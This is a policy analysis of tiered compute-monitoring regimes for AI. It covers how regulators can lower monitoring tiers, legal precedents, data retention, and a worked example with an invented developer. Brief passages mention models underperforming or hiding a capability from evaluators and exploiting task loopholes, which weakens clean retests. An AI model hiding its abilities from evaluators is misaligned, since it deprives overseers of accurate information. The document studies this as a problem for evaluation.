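US agencies that have discretion must explain a reversal. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration scrapped the rule in 1981, arguing that most manufacturers would choose belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to rescind a rule, just as it does to adopt one. The Court faulted the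 department for not considering a requirement for airbags alone. A monitoring agency that went straight from Tier 3 to Tier 0 without considering the tiers between would make much the same mistake.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made reversals somewhat easier. An agency can change its policy without proving that the new one is better, as long as the law permits the new policy and the agency has good reasons for it and believes it is better. But the agency must explain the change in more detail if the new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Lowering a tier because of a failed replication would contradict an earlier finding, so the regulator would have to explain why it now trusts the second laboratory more than the first.

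These rules do not cover every order. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind both rulings, so the Commerce Department could lift its order against Anthropic's models without publishing such an explanation. A president can also revoke an executive order at will, as Trump did with the 2023 order on AI.

A European government that lowered its monitoring too far could face a complaint under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the CJEU, set the main test in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). Authorities breach the duty if they knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. States must also regulate dangerous activities.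 In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the court found a violation because officials had ignored an expert's warning about methane at a rubbish tip, where an explosion later killed 39 people.

Neither ruling requires a particular form of surveillance. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that one academic thinks abandoning data retention entirely could breach the duty to protect life. Others disagree, because legislatures have wide discretion and there is little evidence that retention works. Mildebrath and González Vidal expect that a duty to retain data would arise only in exceptional circumstances, if at all. A government would be most exposed to legal challenge if it stopped all monitoring, without explanation, while its own evaluators still believed that a model could help someone make a pathogen. A reasoned move from Tier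 3 to Tier 2 would be much easier to defend.

If a treaty sets the tiers, one government usually cannot lower them alone. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw because of changed circumstances only if, among other things, the parties did not foresee the change. A government could hardly claim that changes in AI capabilities were unforeseen if the treaty was written to respond to them, so the treaty would need its own procedure for lowering tiers.

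The voting rule in that procedure matters. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was breaking the deal. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a single veto was enough to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. A monitoring treaty could reverse the default, so a tier would lapse unless the parties voted to keep it. Governments that feared a rival's secret project would probably not sign such a treaty.

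### Evidence for lowering

Models rarely lose capabilities, so the evidence for lowering a tier will usually show that the original finding was wrong, that misuse has become harder, or that compute records no longer help to prevent the harm.

A failed replication is direct evidence against the original finding, but a single failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, as in the earlier voting example, that an evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a real capability and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. Suppose also that the regulator initially saw a 20% chance that the model had the capability.

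| Results so far | Probability that the capability exists |
|---|---|
| One positive finding | 78% |
| One positive, one failed replication | 53% |
| One positive, two failed replications | 26% |

If Tier 3 requires the capability to be more likely than not, the regulator should keep the tier after the first failed retest and lower it after the second. These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, which is optimistic when they use similar methods. If a second team finds out why the first result was wrong, for example because the model exploited a loophole in the task, that is much better evidence than several unexplained failures. The regulator should also fix the number of retests in advance, since it could otherwise keep commissioning them until it got the answer it wanted.

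The US government let Anthropic restore its models in July 2026 because their safeguards had improved. Safeguards justify less monitoring only of people who use a model through its developer, because they don't restrict anyone using a stolen copy. They can also fail quickly if someone finds a new bypass, so a tier lowered because of safeguards should rise automatically when testers get past them. The law would also have to base the tier on the risk of misuse, since safeguards don't change what the underlying model can do.

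Outside defences can reduce the harm a capability does. For example, software makers can fix the flaws a model can find, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. But these defences work only if people use them. Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack, but it still hit more than 200,000 computers. A regulator would therefore need to know how many important systems had installed a fix. If a model kept finding new flaws, people would have to keep installing new fixes.

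It is much less clear what to do when a capability becomes common. If a dozen developers' models, some free to download, can do what one model could do a year earlier, closely monitoring the first model's developer achieves little. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable bypass. But more people can then misuse the capability, which is an argument for monitoring more of them.

Whether to lower the tier depends largely on how much compute the misuse requires. Compute monitoring was never much help against a novice seeking weapons advice, so the regulator may as well lower the tier in that case. For automated AI research, monitoring more customers could still be useful.

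Monitoring everyone closely would be hard to justify under European case law. Broader, lighter monitoring would probably be better, with usage reports from more large customers under Tier 1 replacing the classification of a few customers' work under Tier 3.

### How graded systems have behaved

France imposes what critics describe as permanent retention through one-year orders. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) required companies to keep the data for a year, and the Première ministre's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022) replaced it when it expired. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the researcher L. M. Landerer, who finds that the French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat of this kind since 1994. The CJEU held that general retention "cannot be systematic in nature", but it set no maximum number of renewals. Experts still disagree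 about whether the French practice complies.

Denmark's data retention law took effect on 30 March 2022 and limits each order to one year. The justice ministry's 2025 order, *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering af trafikdata*, expired on 29 March 2026. A successor with the same title, published by Retsinformation, Denmark's official legal database, took effect the next day. If coverage has been unbroken since 2022, this is the fifth consecutive order. Soon after the scheme began, Lund called the threat level behind it "semi-permanent" in *The new Danish data retention law*.

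The annex to the current Danish order sets out the evidence for renewing it. The ministry counted five terrorism charges and four convictions in 2025 as support for its finding of a serious terrorist threat, although 42 people had been charged in 2021. There were no charges, prosecutions or convictions for espionage in 2025, but the ministry concluded that this could not change its assessment of the espionage threat. It reached the same conclusion about the lack of known cyberattack cases. The security service expected the threat from Russia to grow whether the war in Ukraine froze or escalated.

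Some of this is reasonable, because spies often go undetected and the figures generally leave out charges that prosecutors have kept secret. But if cases count as evidence of a threat and a lack of cases never counts as evidence against it, the statistics can only support renewal. The annex does give one example of a threat that could fall. Militant Islamists in Denmark were focusing less on planning attacks and more on recruitment, and the terrorism analysts thought this could reduce the threat from them if it continued.

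Ireland requires a judge's approval before each data retention order. The Law Society of Ireland's *McEntee obtains new order on data retention* reports that the High Court granted a second 12-month order in June 2024, a year after the first. Only the government's side was present at the private hearing, so nobody argued against another order.

The United States had a different kind of graded system, a colour-coded public alert about terrorism. It began in March 2002 with five levels, from green (low) to red (severe). It started at yellow, the middle level, and never dropped to blue or green. The government raised the national level to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and each time returned it to yellow within 10 to 30 days. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to bomb transatlantic flights, the government raised the level for commercial aviation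 to orange, where it stayed until the system closed in April 2011.

Cost may explain why the national level came down and the aviation level did not. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that an orange alert was costing cities about $70 million a week, so mayors had a strong reason to press for its end. Airports and passengers, by contrast, got used to the extra screening. If the same is true of compute, a tier that is expensive for providers may come down sooner than a cheap one that reveals more about their customers.

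The replacement system gives every alert an end date, and the government can extend an alert only if it has new information or the threat changes. The government issued no alerts in the system's first four and a half years. In December 2015, the Department of Homeland Security added a milder notice, the bulletin, to describe general trends. Bulletins also expire, but the department issued a long series of them. Strict limits on a strong measure can lead officials to create a weaker measure that is easier to keep in place.

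Nuclear inspections are the best example of monitoring being reduced because of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. A state can also accept the agency's 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice. The IAEA then looks for any sign that the state has diverted declared material or hidden other nuclear activities. If it finds none, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use and introduce "integrated safeguards", which reduce routine inspections. For example, it may check spent fuel for diversion once a year instead of every three months, with some inspections unannounced.

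In 2001, Australia became the first country under integrated safeguards. Japan, which has a much larger nuclear industry, brought the Additional Protocol into force in December 1999 and moved to integrated safeguards in September 2004. By the early 2020s, the IAEA was reaching the peaceful-use conclusion for more than 70 states a year. It reviews the conclusion annually, so inspections can increase again if a state becomes less open.

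States that first reveal more get fewer inspections in return. The evidence is also about their own conduct, and a good record can build up over time. A compute provider could earn a lower tier in a similar way, by showing year after year that it had too few unverified chip-hours to hide a forbidden training run.

The comparison has limits, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot count the copies of a model. Japan's progress to lighter inspections also took almost five years, a period in which several generations of AI models would appear.

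### Expiry, review and requests

If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, Article 52(5) of the AI Act lets the provider request a reassessment once six months have passed. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

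The procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can instead argue at the time of notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The criteria for reassessment include a model's size, training data, compute, capabilities and number of users, but not the provider's safeguards, so a company that had greatly improved them might have no grounds for a request. Because a request must give new reasons, a provider that thinks the original designation was a mistake has to go to the EU's courts, normally within two months.

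| Procedure | If nobody acts | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The tier falls | Renewal becomes routine, or the tier falls while the danger remains | French and Danish retention orders |
| Scheduled review | The tier stays | The reviewer can confirm the tier with little effort | Quarterly review in California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act |
| Lowering on request | The tier stays | Only those who know about the monitoring and can afford to contest it will ask | Article 52(5) |

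Automatic expiry suits Tiers 3 and 4 because customers may not know why they are under monitoring. Requests from the developer work better in Tier 2, where it can test its own model. Regular reviews suit the basic records in Tier 0 because these affect many customers slightly, so none of them has much reason to complain.

None of these procedures removes the main reason tiers tend to stay high, which is that the official in charge risks more by lowering a tier too early than too late. An official who lowers a tier before an attack will have to explain the decision, while the burden of keeping a tier a year too long falls on companies and customers, who mostly cannot prove that it was unnecessary. The absence of an attack does not prove it, because successful monitoring would have the same result.

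Combining several threats in one order makes a reduction even less likely. Denmark's order is based on terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks, and the ministry found each serious. If each threat had an independent 20% chance of receding in a given year, the chance of all three receding that year would be 0.8% (0.2³). A compute order that cited biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research would be just as hard to end. Each order should therefore name one capability and expire separately.

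It would also help if the written reasons for an order stated what would end it. The Danish ministry could have said in 2025 how many years without an espionage case would change its view. The figure might have been high, but the public could have held the ministry to it. Another option is to lower the tier by one step each time an order expires, unless the regulator justifies keeping it. An official who allowed a move from Tier 3 to Tier 2 would take a much smaller risk than one who ended monitoring.

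### Records that outlive the tier

Ending an order stops new collection, but existing records usually stay in storage. Under the French statute, an order's expiry does not change how long companies must keep data they already hold. Collection under Denmark's current order ends on 29 March 2027, but companies must keep the last records until 29 March 2028. If collection runs at a steady rate, half the records held when the order ends will still be in storage six months later.

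Keeping the records collected under the higher tier lets investigators examine a threat discovered late. But the reason for collecting them may no longer apply, particularly if the original finding was wrong. Old telephone data is also less useful than fresh data. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite figures from 2011 showing that around 90% of the data police requested was no more than six months old at the time of the first request, and around 70% was no more than three months old. Compute investigations might need older records, because a training run can last for months and evaluators may take months more to test the model. A regulator could still reasonably shorten the storage period when it lowers a tier. If it lowers the tier because the finding was wrong, it should delete the extra records immediately.

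EU law already requires companies to destroy targeted data irreversibly at the end of the storage period, under the CJEU's 2016 ruling in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025, *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*). This duty does not cover copies that officials have already obtained. Under Tier 2 or 4, auditors would have notes on a lab's research, and under Tier 3 the regulator might have used customers' chip signals to improve its classifier. A deletion rule should name everyone who holds the data and say whether the regulator can keep using a classifier trained on it.

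Officials will be tempted to use the remaining records for new purposes. Denmark's 2022 law let police do this with national-security data until the *G.D.* judgment, six days after the law took effect. According to Lund, the judgment left police with very limited access. French law still appears to let investigators order a quick freeze of data that companies stored for national security, then obtain the frozen data for a criminal case. A compute law should therefore state that freezing a record does not change what officials may use it for.

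Courts may exclude records from unlawful monitoring. The CJEU's 2020 judgment requires criminal courts to disregard evidence from unlawful general data retention if the defendants cannot comment on it effectively, the evidence concerns a field the judges do not know, and it is likely to have a decisive influence. Chip signals interpreted by a classifier could easily meet all three conditions. A prosecutor relying on them would need to give the defence the data and a way to test the classifier.

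Lowering the tier may also be the first moment when a customer can usefully challenge the monitoring. *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* also requires authorities to notify people whose data they have accessed once notification would no longer endanger an investigation, as *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* explains. A customer might want a court to order deletion, correct a false classification or award compensation. The government could reply that the case no longer matters because the monitoring has ended. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had taken a man off its No Fly List after he sued, but it had not shown that it would not put him back on.

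Deletion can destroy the evidence that a customer needs for these challenges. A short holding period would solve most of the problem. The regulator would notify customers when it lowered the tier and seal their records so that officials could not use them. It would destroy the records after perhaps 90 days unless a customer objected. If one did, a court would keep only that customer's records until the case ended.

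## A worked example with numbers

Tarn, an invented AI developer, rents its chips from Holt, an invented cloud company. Over about eighteen months, Tarn trains a large model, two evaluators find a dangerous capability in it, two retests find nothing, and the regulator raises the monitoring tier and lowers it again. Figures with a named source come from real runs or tests, and all others are illustrative.

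### When the training run becomes visible

Tarn rents 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, together they perform

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, and uses about 69 million chip-hours.

Suppose a customer enters Tier 1 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Holt doesn't know the utilisation, so it assumes 100%. At that rate, Tarn could have reached the threshold after 2 million seconds, about 23 days, so Holt reports Tarn to the regulator then, five weeks before the run ends.

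A fixed reporting schedule could miss the whole run. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers submit usage reports twice a year. If Tarn started the day after one report, the next report would reach the regulator about four months after the run had finished.

Tarn's notification should arrive before Holt's report. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Tarn would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 6, so it would have to notify by day 20, and probably earlier because it planned the run. If Holt reported Tarn on day 23 and Tarn had notified nobody, the regulator would have good reason to ask why.

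The length of the run depends heavily on the 40% assumption. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, gives an average utilisation of about 21% in the main training phase and a peak of 31%. *Thomson* (2026), another developer's report, uses 85% for its main phase, though the two may not define utilisation in the same way. Tarn's run would take 110 days at 21% and 27 days at 85%. Holt would still report on day 23 in both cases, which is a good reason to calculate the maximum. With Nvidia's B200, which *Thomson* lists at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run would take 26 days at 40% utilisation and Holt would report after 10.

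An auditor checking Tarn's figures later might also find more chip-hours than the declared run should need. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might really use 1.5 × 10²⁵. At that ratio, Tarn's run would take 87 days and 104 million chip-hours. Unless the rules specify how developers should declare repeated operations, a developer could hide a second run half the size of the first in the extra 35 million chip-hours.

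None of these totals shows that Tarn is training a model rather than serving customers. Tier 3 would add that information. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the meter detected at least 96% of them, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Even with rates that good, most alarms would be false if few customers were training. Suppose Holt had 200 large customers, each with its own meter, and only one was training. One reading from each meter would produce on average 0.96 true alarms and 2 false ones, so only about a third of alarms would be correct. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this as a base-rate trap, in which false alarms far outnumber true ones because there are very few targets among the many people being watched.

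### What one positive test supports

Tarn spends four months after the run improving and testing its model, then licenses it to twelve companies that run it on Holt's chips. On day 180, a government institute tests whether the model can find serious software flaws without human help. Suppose one in ten models of this size has the capability. The test detects it in nine out of ten models that have it, and wrongly flags one in ten models that don't.

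Out of 100 such models, 10 have the capability, and the test flags 9 of them. The other 90 lack it, but the test flags 9 of those too. A flagged model therefore has a 50% chance of having the capability.

That is enough for Tier 2 but just short of Tier 3, which requires the capability to be more likely than not. The regulator therefore makes its Tier 3 order provisional for 30 days, until an evaluator outside the government confirms the finding, and issues a separate Tier 2 order. Nobody suspects Tarn or its customers of hiding anything, so Tier 4 doesn't apply.

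On day 205, the outside evaluator's test is also positive. If it has the same error rates as the institute's test and the two tests' errors are independent, the chance rises from 50% to 90%. A court confirms the Tier 3 order on day 210.

The independence of the two tests matters a great deal. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, a paper on medical screening, warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not give an independent result, and recommends a different kind of test. Suppose both evaluators used tasks with the same loophole. A model without the capability that had tested positive once might then have a 50% chance of testing positive again, while a model with the capability would do so 95% of the time. The second positive would raise the probability that the model has the capability only to 66%. That still meets the standard for Tier 3, but it leaves about a one-in-three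 chance that the regulator is monitoring twelve customers unnecessarily.

The starting figure of one in ten matters just as much. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violence, divides the rate at which a test flags true cases by the rate at which it flags false ones. This ratio is 9 for Tarn's test (90% ÷ 10%), so each independent positive multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by 9. If only one model in a hundred had the capability, a test would need a ratio of at least 99 for a single positive to mean a 50% chance. Tarn's test would give 8% after one positive and 45% after two, so even two positives would not justify Tier 3. The capability is probably more common among models above a compute threshold, so testing only those models makes the regulator's positive results more reliable.

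Real tests of similar abilities can disagree. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found that access did not make novices more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, although so few people in either group finished that the result is not very informative. A trigger set to fire when novices' success doubled would have fired on the computer tasks but not on the laboratory ones.

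### Why lowering needs better tests than raising

If the institute's positive were the only result, one negative retest of the same quality would lower the chance that the model has the capability from 50% to 10%. If the retest would detect the capability only half the time, because the model underperformed or the testers lacked skill, the chance would fall only to about 36%. After two positives, the gap between these outcomes is wider.

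| Results so far | Retests that catch 90% | Retests that catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 50% | 50% |
| One positive, one clean retest | 10% | 36% |
| Two positives | 90% | 90% |
| Two positives, one clean retest | 50% | 83% |
| Two positives, two clean retests | 10% | 74% |

Both kinds of retest wrongly flag one in ten models that lack the capability. When the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, a positive result still multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 5, down from 9. A clean result divides those odds by only 1.8, also down from 9. A positive result from a weak test is still credible because models without the capability are seldom flagged, but a clean result is much less informative because the test misses the capability half the time.

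Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, share Karnofsky's doubt that tests can rule out a capability, and add that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on what a model could do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate set-ups might get better performance from the models. A regulator will therefore often not know whether a retest belongs in the 90% or the 50% column.

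This undermines the claim that a tiered regime is symmetrical. The same rule can apply in both directions, with Tier 3 in force whenever a model is more likely than not to have the capability. But on the weak test, two positive results would raise that probability from 10% to 74%, while two clean results would lower it only from 90% to 74%. Getting it below 50% would take four clean retests.

Extra retests might not help much either. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second catches fewer of the cases the first missed. If a model hides an ability from one team, it may well hide it from the next. If the second weak retest caught only 20% of what the first had missed, it would lower the chance from 83% to 82%.

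The law could restore some of the symmetry by requiring testers to prove their method before a clean result counts. They would run it on another model known to have the capability and show how often they found it. This is feasible for software flaws but much harder for biological weapons, because no model has been confirmed to have that capability.

### The calendar

The calendar assumes good, independent retests, orders that last 90 days, and a 90-day holding period before the regulator destroys records.

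| Day | What happens | Chance of the capability | Highest tier in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The training run begins | 10% | Tier 0 |
| 23 | Holt reports Tarn's usage | 10% | Tier 1 |
| 58 | The training run ends | 10% | Tier 1 |
| 180 | First positive test; the regulator issues both orders | 50% | Tier 3, provisional |
| 205 | Second positive test | 90% | Tier 3, provisional |
| 210 | A court reviews and confirms the Tier 3 order | 90% | Tier 3 |
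| 270 | Both orders expire; the regulator renews them | 90% | Tier 3 |
| 350 | First clean retest | 50% | Tier 3 |
| 360 | The Tier 3 order lapses; the regulator renews Tier 2 and seals the Tier 3 records | 50% | Tier 2, for Tarn only |
| 430 | Second clean retest | 10% | Tier 2, for Tarn only |
| 450 | The Tier 2 order lapses; the regulator seals Tarn's records and destroys the Tier 3 records | 10% | Tier 1 |
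| 540 | The regulator destroys Tarn's Tier 2 records | 10% | Tier 1 |

The twelve customers spend 180 days in Tier 3, and Tarn spends 270 days making disclosures. The first clean retest happens to finish ten days before an expiry date. If it had finished on day 280, the customers would have waited 80 days for relief unless the law let them ask for it sooner. Under a rule like the AI Act's six-month wait before requesting a reassessment, Tarn could not have asked for one until about day 363.

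Tier 2 ends while there is still a 10% chance that Tarn's model has the capability. If the harm that monitoring would prevent is more than nine times its cost, then under the formula for the burden of proof, the tier should stay. But the chance was also 10% on day 0, before anyone had tested the model, so a regulator that kept Tier 2 at 10% would have to apply it to every untested model of that size.

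Oversight would last much longer if each retest caught the capability only half the time. With a clean retest every 80 days, the chance would not fall below 50% until the fourth, on day 590, and Tier 3 would lapse on day 630. The customers would spend 450 days under classification instead of 180. Tarn's disclosures would continue until day 990, because it would take eight clean retests to bring the chance back to 10%.

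### A contested certificate

Suppose the evaluator who reports the clean retest on day 350 gave the model only two hours for each task, and the test actually detects the capability half the time. The regulator takes the certificate at face value, puts the chance that the model has the capability at 50% and lets Tier 3 lapse, although the correct figure is 83%.

Outside reviewers have raised similar doubts about real findings. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's finding on novel weapons, but the reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources in one automated task, and note that only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey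 of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers.

In Tarn's case, someone outside the regulator could notice the mistake if evaluators had to publish the time, computing power and tools they gave the model. A member of the expert panel reads the certificate, sees the two-hour limit and sends an alert on day 375. The regulator, which has 14 days to respond publicly, asks the institute to rerun the test with more time. The new test is positive on day 420, which raises the chance from 83% to 98%, and the regulator issues a new Tier 3 order the same day.

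The mistake left 60 days of the twelve customers' computing unclassified. Holt's usage totals still show how much compute they used in that time, but not what they used it for. The regulator will not destroy the sealed records from the first order until day 450, so it can ask a court to let it use them. If the panel had taken another month to notice the mistake, the regulator would already have destroyed them.

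A tier can also fall because someone rewrites the trigger. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's models may meet the old description but not the new one. If each order quoted the trigger in force when testing began, readers could compare it with the certificate to see whether the model or the wording had changed.

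A missed review is easier to notice if orders expire by default. If the regulator forgot to renew on day 270, Holt would have to stop classifying its customers' work, and the regulator would see the data stop. If orders continued by default, the twelve customers could remain in Tier 3 until someone checked the date. However, an accidental expiry would also end a tier that a 90% chance justified, and a rule that a repeat order needs new evidence would prevent the regulator from correcting the clerical mistake. The law would therefore need a grace period of perhaps a week for orders that a court had already confirmed.
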